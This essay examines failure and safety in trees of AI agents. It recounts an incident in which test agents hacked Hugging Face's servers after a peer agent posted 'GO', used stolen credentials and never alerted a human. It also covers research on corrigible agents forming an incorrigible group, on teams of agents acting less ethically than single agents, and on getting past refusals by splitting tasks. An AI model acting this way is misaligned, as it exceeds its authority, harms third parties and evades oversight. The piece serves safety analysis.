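Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. OpenAI describes one that was going to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped itself, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent wrote GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent responded, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

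The first agent was right to ask whether the action was allowed, but the GO it accepted contained no new information about that. The GO came from an agent with no more authority than the first, and the deadline left little time to think about that. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, false claims likewise spread much further when they were worded officially or urgently.

Other agents overcame their doubts without being given an order. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." This is closer to conformity than to obedience, so a rule against taking orders from strangers would not have stopped this agent.

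Some agents refused. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." OpenAI says that a few took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. Others refused only some actions. One agent that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines decided against it on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

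In one case, an agent with access to somebody's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It judged that this might count as social engineering, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that had found and shared the Hugging Face credentials, so the agent that objected to possible social engineering had apparently also helped with the break-in.

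The email case also shows that deference can restrain agents. The agent that asked for consent dropped its plan because a peer told it to, which is much the same reason the other agent went ahead after the GO. Agents that are more suspicious of one another would ignore more bad orders but might also ignore more vetoes.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators say how many agents refused. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents joined, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other projects.

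No agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts reported the attack to a human. A search found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, but none of them tried. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board with the same agents that were causing the problem.

### What six days could establish

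The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

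OpenAI also chose the data. The transcripts it first provided contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gap, it supplied a fuller set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on analysis agents that ran one of the two models in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They warn that the summaries may make the agents in the attack seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They ran one search specifically for team structures but had no time to read much of what it found.

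These limits affect some numbers more than others. The total of about 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, since a simple text search can find agents that used the board. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on a language model's judgment of what each agent was doing. The coordinator's 10% is less reliable still, because it compares counts from two different methods of recognizing an assignment. The agents were probably organized roughly as a hierarchy, but its size and depth are uncertain.

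OpenAI's accounts cover more, including training and the events after July 13. But OpenAI is explaining its own failure, and the outside investigators did not check the accounts.

### Appointed orchestrators

Unlike agents in an ordinary agent tree, the agents on the message board had separate tasks and no common user, and their coordinators had appointed themselves. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how often a legitimate orchestrator leads its subagents into serious harm.

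The impossible tasks also matter, because an agent that can finish its work has less reason to look for help. Agents in everyday use also get impossible tasks, such as when a brief tells a subagent to copy a table that no longer exists, but their instructions can allow them to stop and say so. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

OpenAI had also switched off or left out many of the safeguards that protect its products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later tests, which OpenAI calls preliminary, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions of a commercial product. But if a hundredfold reduction lowered the rate from 50% to 0.5%, about six agents in a group of 1,200 would still attempt a break-in, and they could try to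 recruit the others. The tests didn't measure obedience, so they don't show whether an agent in a commercial product would also have accepted the GO.

No person with authority stepped in during the attack either, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier opportunities to do so. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to a hacking test and an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. An owner who gives a tree of agents one job and reads their questions is in a better position to intervene, if the agents ask any.

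The agents in this attack needed little reason to treat an order as authorization, and this is the part of the case that applies best to commercial products. Subagents in those products also read shared files, web pages and other agents' reports, any of which can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction. A harness that marks which messages really come from the orchestrator would help subagents tell such sentences from real orders.

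It would not help if the orchestrator is wrong. Suppose the shop's deleting subagent asks, "There are payments without matching orders. Should I proceed?" and the orchestrator, which has misread the report, replies, "GO. You have six minutes." The message is genuine and comes from the agent the owner put in charge. The subagent is safer if it asks for something the orchestrator can't supply just by insisting, such as a current count of the unmatched payments or a confirmation from the owner.

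## How an ordinary fault becomes a catastrophe

A mistaken order to delete the shop's old database only produces an error message if the subagent that receives it has no permission to delete anything. Many other faults in agent trees lead only to repeated work or a late result. A fault becomes a catastrophe only when several conditions hold at once, and most of them depend on how people have set up the tree and the systems around it.

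### Four conditions

In the shop, a fault turns into a permanent loss if all of the following are true:

- An agent has the authority to do serious harm, such as permission to delete a database or send payments.
- The agent takes an action that nobody can undo.
- The harm is complete before a person reviews the action.
- No agent at any level of the tree has detected the fault.

An action can be impossible to undo because it destroys something, or because its effects leave the shop's control, as when an agent emails every customer. The speed of a failure matters only relative to how often someone checks for it. An owner who reads messages once an hour won't see a 20-second deletion in time to stop it, and one who checks the accounts once a quarter can miss a month of wrong refunds. Reid and colleagues also note that some failures do their damage gradually, and they advise organizations to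 ask how far a harm could spread, how quickly it would grow, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would set off other failures.

The first three conditions are usually fixed before the run begins, so all four can hold together often. If the shop's deleting subagent always has permission, and the deletion is always permanent and always takes seconds, only detection is left to chance. If 2% of runs then contain a fault that makes the deletion wrong and that no agent detects, 2% of runs end in catastrophe. If each condition instead held in a tenth of runs, independently of the others, all four would hold in one run in 10,000.

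### The same fault with two endings

Suppose the new database rejects 4,000 old orders because they have no postcode. The copying subagent's script skips them, and the subagent reports that the copy is complete. The checking subagent compares every record in the new database with its original and finds no differences, but it doesn't look for originals that have no copy. At two o'clock the orchestrator orders the deletion, which takes 20 seconds, and the owner doesn't plan to check on the work until half past two.

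In one run, the database server keeps deleted databases for 30 days. On Thursday a customer asks about an old order that the owner can't find. The owner restores the old database and has the missing orders copied. The job finishes a few days late.

In another run, the server erases deleted databases immediately and the shop has no other copy. Every brief, report and command is the same as before, with the same timing. On Thursday the owner learns that 4,000 orders can't be recovered.

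The agents did no better in the run that ended in a delay. The two sets of transcripts match up to the deletion, and the only difference in setup was a server setting. A long record of harmless mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a tree is safe, unless someone knows why they were harmless. The protection from the server setting can also run out. If no customer had asked about an old order until the 31st day, both runs would have ended in permanent loss.

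### Perrow's argument

It is tempting to conclude that the owner only had to change one setting. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will always contain another such weakness that nobody has thought of. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Small faults are unavoidable. Parts break, people make mistakes, and designs contain errors.
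2. In an interactively complex system, faults can combine in ways that the designers didn't plan and that operators can't understand at the time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can step in before the damage spreads.
4. Safety devices add parts and interactions of their own, so engineers can't remove the danger by adding more of them.

Perrow concluded that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

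Small faults are common in agent trees. Even the best model in Writer's evaluation failed about one in seven delegated tasks.

Interactive complexity depends on the job. When subagents change shared systems, their actions can combine in ways nobody planned, as when one agent copied a faulty service two seconds before another repaired the original. A tree that researches a market is simpler, because its subagents read separate websites and the orchestrator combines their findings only in its summary. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) adds that people can read the messages between agents, whereas the inner workings of a large model are hard to interpret. That is an advantage over a chemical plant, where operators have to infer from gauges what is happening inside a tank. But a large tree can produce more text than anyone has time to read.

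Only some steps are tightly coupled. The copying can stop for an hour without harm, and the orchestrator can wait for a late report. Switching the website to another database while customers are ordering leaves much less slack, and a permanent deletion leaves none once it has begun. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the similar term "strong coupling" for agents so close and so alike that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. Subagents that share a model fit this description even when their schedule has plenty of slack.

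The premise about safety devices is only partly true of agent trees. Retries and replacement subagents are meant to rescue stalled work, but they can overload a database. An extra checker may make the orchestrator more confident without giving it better information. But removing a subagent's permission to delete eliminates a possible interaction and adds almost no new ones.

Perrow's conclusion therefore applies best to large trees of agents that change live systems and have lasting permissions. Even for these, the conclusion is only that an accident will happen "eventually". It gives no rate, so no period without accidents could refute it. If the rate were one accident per million runs, a company that moves its database once could ignore the argument, but a company that sells the same tree for a million such jobs would have a 63% chance of at least one accident.

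### Reliable organizations and safe ones

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organizations such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which avoid catastrophe in dangerous work. They credited this safety to habits such as reporting small faults early, training constantly, and letting whoever is nearest a problem stop the work, regardless of rank.

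Some of these habits would suit an agent tree. For example, the shop could let any subagent halt the deletion. But a carrier's crew can recognize that something looks wrong because they have worked together for months, while a subagent starts with a fresh context and may have only its brief. An agent also needs a reason to stop the work, and the shop's checking subagent had none because it believed that everything was fine.

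Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that both schools define the problem badly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes them for being ambiguous about key concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but that may not be safe. A subagent that carries out every deletion order within 20 seconds is reliable, and its reliability makes a wrong order more dangerous.

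Leveson describes accidents as failures of control. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that, increasingly, "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed", because the trouble lies in the design and in how components interact. The remedy is to state what must never happen and make sure that something in the system prevents it. In the shop, the constraint might be that every order must always exist in at least one database. The owner relied on the orchestrator to enforce this, but the orchestrator relied on a report that didn't cover whether the constraint held.

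This weakens Perrow's argument, because the owner doesn't have to foresee every way an accident could happen. Missing postcodes, misread status codes and premature deletions would all break the same constraint. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on risks in companies' multi-agent systems, takes a related approach and looks for properties that are lost when one agent hands work to another.

Leveson's approach is harder to apply when an orchestrator decides during the run how many subagents to start and what each may do. An engineer can study a chemical plant's chain of control before the plant opens, but an agent tree's chain of control may be different in every run. Something that stays the same between runs, such as the database's own permissions, therefore needs to enforce the constraint.

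### Software can be paused and copied

Software seems to avoid two problems with nuclear reactors, which keep producing heat after shutdown and can't be duplicated for practice. The shop can suspend all its agents with one command and rehearse the whole move on a copy of the data. Hyland and colleagues note that the handoffs between agents are natural points at which to log, check or interrupt the work. But Reid and colleagues retell a case in which The AI Scientist, an experimental research system, wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and the processes multiplied until somebody intervened by hand.

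This is a good reply for the agents themselves, and it is the main reason Perrow's examples don't carry over directly. It works less well for the world the agents act on. Pausing them doesn't pause the shop's customers, and it can't bring back an email or a payment. Somebody also has to know that a pause is needed. In both of the shop's runs, the owner had a working stop button but no reason to press it until Thursday.

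A copy of the data is most useful before the run. If the owner rehearsed the move on the copy and then counted the orders, they would find that 4,000 were missing before any real orders were lost. A rehearsal can't reproduce everything that happens during the real move, though, because the orders customers place during it come in only once.

### Does an aligned orchestrator make the tree safe?

The orchestrator writes the briefs and can stop the work, but aligning it alone with its users' intentions may not make the tree safe. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason for doubt in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude about agents made up of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. He calls the whole a superagent when it is useful to explain its behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, as we do with its members.

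Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. He wants one that describes the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object and can express conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Without one, nobody can work out in general what a group will pursue from what each member pursues.

One commenter objected that the key question is still whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit replied that the whole isn't necessarily more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has only a little agency as a group. On this view, the superagent in an agent tree is the whole tree, and the orchestrator is only one part of it.

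This reply corrects how the objection describes the system but doesn't refute it. An orchestrator has much more control over its subagents than the chair of a tea society has over the members. The commenter is right that the orchestrator's alignment matters a great deal, because a badly aligned one would be dangerous.

Even an orchestrator that wants exactly what the shop's owner wants would order the deletion, because it has read in both reports that the copy is complete. Its good intentions would protect the shop only if it also learned of every important fault and no subagent could do serious harm without its approval.

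A developer could try to meet these requirements by giving the orchestrator all the information and authority. Hyland and colleagues warn that it would then become "the new monolith", a single agent whose mistakes nothing else can check. They prefer to limit every agent, including the orchestrator, and to separate the agent that proposes an action from whatever approves it. Their case rests on argument and analogies with human institutions, and they accept that groups of limited agents can behave unpredictably too.

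### Agents that would each wait, but not together

A group of agents may not be corrigible even if every agent in it is. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, change it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to people with legitimate authority, from submissive agents, which follow any instruction, even a malicious one.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give corrigibility a narrower definition that they can calculate with. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as the alternatives:

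$$u(\text{wait}) \ge \max\{u(\text{act}),\, u(\text{off})\}.$$

An agent has a reason to wait when the person knows more than it does, but also a reason not to when the person sometimes makes the wrong choice.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint profit is

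$$0.4\,u_1 + 0.6\,u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the profits that each would make alone. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with an average estimate of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, at −0.48. The manager knows the true profits but doesn't always choose the better option. If a single campaign would make a profit of 1, for example, the manager approves it 73% of the time.

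Each cell shows the profit that agent 1 expects, followed by the profit that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent scraps its campaign, the other prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). Each agent is therefore corrigible by itself.

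Now suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 expects 0.39 but would expect 0.41 if it launched, because the manager could then no longer run only the campaign that agent 1 thinks will lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone. Both have bypassed the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

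Under these assumptions, an agent alone would stop being corrigible if it expected more than 0.5 from its own campaign, and the example's 0.48 is just below that. The problem disappears if the two profits are added together, because each agent's choice then makes the same difference whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of any size is corrigible if all its members are. They regard this case as the exception, and say they found incorrigible groups with many other ways of combining the profits.

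The effects of the shop's actions don't add up in this way, because they depend on the order of the actions. Deleting the old database is useful after the three programs have moved to the new one, but disastrous before then.

The result applies less clearly to agent trees, because the agents in the model choose at the same moment, can't communicate and have no superior. An orchestrator could help in one example from an earlier version of the paper. Two countries' agents detect a cyber threat, and each country gains 6 if both wait for human approval but only 3 if both act. Neither agent would do better by acting if the other waited, so a trusted coordinator could tell both to wait. In the advertising example, agent 1 would still have a reason to disobey the coordinator. No language model made these choices, so the paper shows that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group but not how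 often they do.

### Organizations that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of good behaviour in groups of language models. Single Claude agents and teams of Claude agents worked on the same 12 tasks. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy had to advise a client on a problem like those that had led real companies to break the law. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from loans. In the other two tasks, a manager and several coding agents built software that recommended news articles or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

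The teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted Claude's published principles. Single agents refused more of these tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

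The transcripts suggest two causes. When the manager split up a job, agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections stopped considering the ethics of the whole. Other agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored these agents and later left them out of emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced way to rank articles approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation and didn't point out the conflict.

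An orchestrator that treats a refusal as a stalled task and gives the work to another subagent could make refusals almost disappear. If five subagents would each independently refuse a job half of the time, and any one of them can finish it, the job is refused by all five only about 3% of the time. GTG-1002, the hacking group in Anderson's essay, avoided refusals in a different way, by making each subagent's part of the job look harmless.

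Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model. The table shows how much lower the teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap in ethics between single agents and teams nearly closed on two kinds of task. It stayed the same on the third, where both improved equally. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the team's procedures. All these models are now old, and the researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict. The results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but they don't show that teams usually do. They also suggest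 that training the individual agents better can help, though it isn't guaranteed to.

### What tests before deployment can miss

Testing the whole tree of agents would catch some problems that testing each agent separately misses. According to Anderson, developers seldom did this as of August 2026. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation in their published safety documents was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

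Even a tester with plenty of time can try only a tiny share of the orders in which events might happen. If $k$ agents each take $m$ steps, and each agent's own steps stay in sequence, the number of possible orders is

$$\frac{(km)!}{(m!)^k}.$$

Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways, and four such agents can do so in about $5 \times 10^{21}$ ways. Most of these orders lead to the same result, because two agents that read different tables can't affect each other. The tester needs to find the few that change the result, such as one where a website switches over after a subagent reads and before it writes, and may not know in advance which steps conflict.

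Rare timings are easy to miss for the same reason. 100 test runs will usually miss a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000, but if 10,000 shops then use the tree once each, about ten of them will experience it. More runs help only if the test conditions include whatever causes the fault. If the accounting program produces its heavy monthly report on the last day of the month, running more tests on the 12th won't show what happens when the report and the copying run at the same time.

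The size of the tree may also change after testing, and larger groups can develop biases that no single agent has. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes this happening in experiments where groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games. Size and structure don't always matter so much. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and found that the ethics gap didn't depend strongly on how they were organized. But an orchestrator that can start 300 subagents may start more than were tested, even during an ordinary job.

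Realistic tests can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. The shop could move one month of orders first, then a year, and compare the totals each time.

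## Finding the fault, stopping the tree and undoing the damage

When the shop's owner discovers that 4,000 old orders are missing, three agents in the logs could be at fault. The copying subagent skipped the orders, the checking subagent didn't look for them, and the orchestrator accepted both reports.

Failure attribution means working out which agent caused a failure, and at which step. Researchers use at least two rules for this, which can blame different agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have let the rest of the run succeed. The earliest decisive error gets the blame. In the shop's case, this is probably the copying subagent's decision to skip the orders. It could also be the orchestrator's brief, since mentioning rejected records there might have let the run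 succeed.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind OrchestraBench, look for the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent. In the shop's case, they would blame the checking subagent. The first rule helps the owner prevent the original mistake, while this one helps repair the safeguard that should have caught it.

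The deleting subagent is not at fault under either rule, although its action did the damage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report published by Australia's industry department in August, gives three reasons why attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognize in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The case of the faulty trial copy on the server cluster is close to the third, since each agent's step looked correct at the time.

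An incomplete record makes it especially hard to judge an orchestrator. The owner needs to know what was in the orchestrator's context when it ordered the deletion. If the harness had already summarized the history, the full log may contain a warning that was no longer in that context. A log of only the agents' outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent had read. Chen and colleagues examined an older collection of 184 failures with such logs and judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

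### How well models find the decisive error

TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in April 2026, contains complete records of 220 failed runs. Of these, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components.

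Experts who had the complete record of each run still disagreed fairly often about which agent was responsible and which step was decisive. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then had a language model search the records for the fault.

| What the model had | Correct agent | Correct step |
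|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record and the task's correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| The same, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |
| Complete record without the correct answer | 59% | 26% |

Runs of the two multi-agent systems averaged about 20 and 29 model calls, so a random guess would find the faulty step roughly 3% to 5% of the time. The model did much better but still named the wrong step in most failures. Re-running the system added only three percentage points to its accuracy. The shop could re-run its job only on a copy of the data.

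Orchestrators and planning components caused 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. Agents that browsed the web or edited files caused roughly half. But Zhu and colleagues attributed most of the failures they analysed to orchestrators. The two teams studied different systems, and blaming whichever agent misses a mistake can also shift blame from the orchestrator to a checker.

In the hand-designed systems Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps. Chen and colleagues link this to initial planning and task assignment. Early errors have more time to affect other work, but in Magentic-One the model found the correct step for only 8% of them, compared with 52% of late errors.

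The models used for the search, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But real runs can be much longer. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods get worse on long records, and the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were often millions of tokens long. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, which fits the shop's failure better than a search for one faulty agent.

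### Stopping every agent

The owner may need to stop the tree long before anyone knows the cause. Ending the orchestrator's process doesn't necessarily end its subagents. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running, unseen, after their supervisor has stopped. In the shop, an orphaned copying subagent could keep overwriting new addresses while the owner tries to repair the database.

They suggest that an orchestrator should pass a shutdown on to its subagents, and that each agent should have a time limit in case this fails. The right limit is hard to choose, because a 30-minute limit could let an orphaned subagent do damage for almost 30 minutes, yet would stop a healthy copying job that needs two hours. A one-minute limit that the harness keeps renewing would avoid both problems, provided the harness stops renewing it when the orchestrator ends.

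A stop order that passes from agent to agent also arrives late. Suppose agents read messages only between steps, and each step takes two minutes. The order then waits an average of one minute at each level, so the lowest agents in a three-level tree stop after about three minutes on average, and six at worst. An agent that hasn't yet read the order may start new subagents. It is safer for the harness to block new agents first and then stop all existing ones directly.

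Stopping the agents doesn't stop commands they have already sent. If the deleting subagent's command has reached the database, the deletion can finish with no agent running. To prevent this, the permission to delete has to be withdrawn before the command arrives, and the database has to check the permission when it does. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit.

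Some changes will be half finished. An order in the shop's database has one row for the customer and more rows for the items. If the copying subagent stops after the customer row, the new database contains an order with no items. A database transaction prevents this by making all the changes in a group or none of them. But a transaction in the shop's database can't include a payment or an email, so someone has to find out which payments were made and which emails were sent.

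### How a retry pays a refund twice

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Mark order 5012 as refunded" is idempotent, and "send this customer $80" isn't. Suppose the owner has a subagent pay the refunds that customers are waiting for:

1. The subagent asks the payment provider to send $80.
2. The provider sends the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives.
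3. The subagent reports a timeout.
4. The orchestrator gives the same brief to a new subagent, which sends another $80.

The first subagent would have seen the same timeout if its request had never reached the provider, and then a retry would have been right. If a fraction $p$ of confirmations is lost and agents retry until they receive one, the shop pays each refund an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

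times. With 300 refunds of $80 and 2% of confirmations lost, it makes about six extra payments and loses about $490.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes rules for agents that don't know whether an action succeeded. A timeout doesn't prove that the action failed, so the agent should check before repeating it, and ask a person if it can't find out. Checking can also mislead the agent. With the paper's test tools, a new post on the social network Weibo can take three minutes to appear in the list of posts, so an agent that looks after ten seconds may wrongly conclude that it has to publish again. The tool for listing posts doesn't cover X at all.

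An idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to its request, is more reliable. The service acts only once on requests with the same label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the label from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. This works when one agent retries promptly. But if the orchestrator gives the retry to a new subagent, the identity changes, so the label changes and the provider pays again.

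The shop could base the label on the refund itself, such as a refund number from its own records, so that every subagent would use the same label. The service has to support such labels, and in the same set of test tools, only one of four social networks does. Without that support, two subagents can each check, find no payment, and pay. OrchestraBench found that retrying doesn't help at all when the fault is in the prompt.

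### What a compensating action can reverse

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that when a long job doesn't fit in one transaction, database engineers divide it into small transactions and give each one a compensating action that undoes its effects. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the steps already done. The shop could switch its accounting program, warehouse program and website back to the old database, in the reverse of the order it moved them. It would also have to copy back any orders that customers had placed in the new one.

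*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. Restoring only the context can cause new harm. If the harness cuts the refund subagent's context back to a point before the payment, the subagent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict such retries.

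Compensation often leaves some harm behind, as these examples from the shop show.

| Mistake | Possible compensation | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund twice | Ask the customer to return the money | The customer refuses |
| Emailing every customer a wrong price | Send a correction | Some customers have already acted on it |
| Sending customers' addresses to another company | Ask the company to delete them | Someone has read or copied them |
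| Deleting a database that has a backup | Restore the backup | Changes made since the backup are lost |
| Deleting the only copy | None | All the data is lost |

The first three mistakes have effects outside the shop. Reid and colleagues note that an organization can't reverse such effects alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts, which are all much slower than agents. They suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. Little research on agents covers how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

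It is better to delay an irreversible action until the rest of the run has passed its checks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes software that does this, and reports fewer failures with irreversible effects, with a modest increase in approvals and time. The method suits the shop's deletion because no other step has to wait for it. It is less suitable for buying a shipping label when the next step needs the label's number. The final check also has to look for orders that didn't arrive. If it compares only those that did, the software will let the deletion go ahead anyway.

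### Safeguards that block correct work

The safeguards can also fail. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. The platform's operators recorded the incidents as they diagnosed them, and took the costs from stored logs. In most cases they also removed the fix and saw the failure return, which is strong evidence that they had found the cause.

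The study has seven findings.

| Finding | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents often stop making progress without causing an error | One agent made the same successful call 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person stopped it |
| A measure of progress may be unable to change | A detector tracked the name of the failing check, which stayed the same while the agent fixed defects |
| Effects can outlast the task that caused them | Events left by earlier attempts made a correct component fail its test |
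| Blaming the wrong agent damages working code | A fault in two components set off repairs in five, and three healthy ones got worse |
| Safeguards often block correct work | The study describes 12 such incidents |
| Some faults appear only when the whole product runs | A website passed its other checks but appeared without its visual design |
| A test may not give stable results | Agents write the tests themselves, and a test may both pass and fail on unchanged code |

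Software that protects ordinary web services often counts errors and cuts off a service that produces too many. It would not have stopped the 54 calls, because all of them succeeded. The platform therefore also measured progress, but one of its detectors was bound to give a false alarm on the third round of repairs. In one run, an agent had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and was one missing entry away from passing, but the detector still reported no change. The run ended with three of its six components working, although all six had worked earlier.

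Attribution matters while a tree is running because a mistake can send a repair to the wrong agent. If an orchestrator relied on a model as accurate as the one in TraceElephant to choose the agent for every repair, about a third of the repairs would go to the wrong one. Shaikh and colleagues want the software not to blame any agent when the evidence is ambiguous.

In the worst of the 12 blocked-work incidents, measured in accepted changes, an agent spent 107 turns without getting any change accepted. A safeguard had limited it to certain files because of a wrong diagnosis, and the defect was in another file that the agent wasn't even allowed to read. Elsewhere, a check rejected 16 changes because it didn't recognize a standard way of using a programming framework. A new test of the running product left out information that the services needed to identify a user. One service correctly refused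 the test's request, and the platform spent about an hour trying to repair that service.

The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. One agent correctly diagnosed a fault and reported it through an appeal process. The process accepted the appeal but applied it to the wrong file, which left no way to repair the fault.

If the platform has twice refused to let an agent change a file that the agent owns, it now allows the change. In one run, this rule let through five changes that the safeguard would have blocked. The rule makes sense for program files that the platform can restore, but it would be dangerous for the shop's deletion, because a subagent could get permission just by asking again. Another of the platform's remedies would suit the shop better. Before the platform starts, it tests 13 of its checks on work known to be correct, and it doesn't start if any check rejects that work.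 The shop could test its order count on a complete copy and on one with 20 orders missing.

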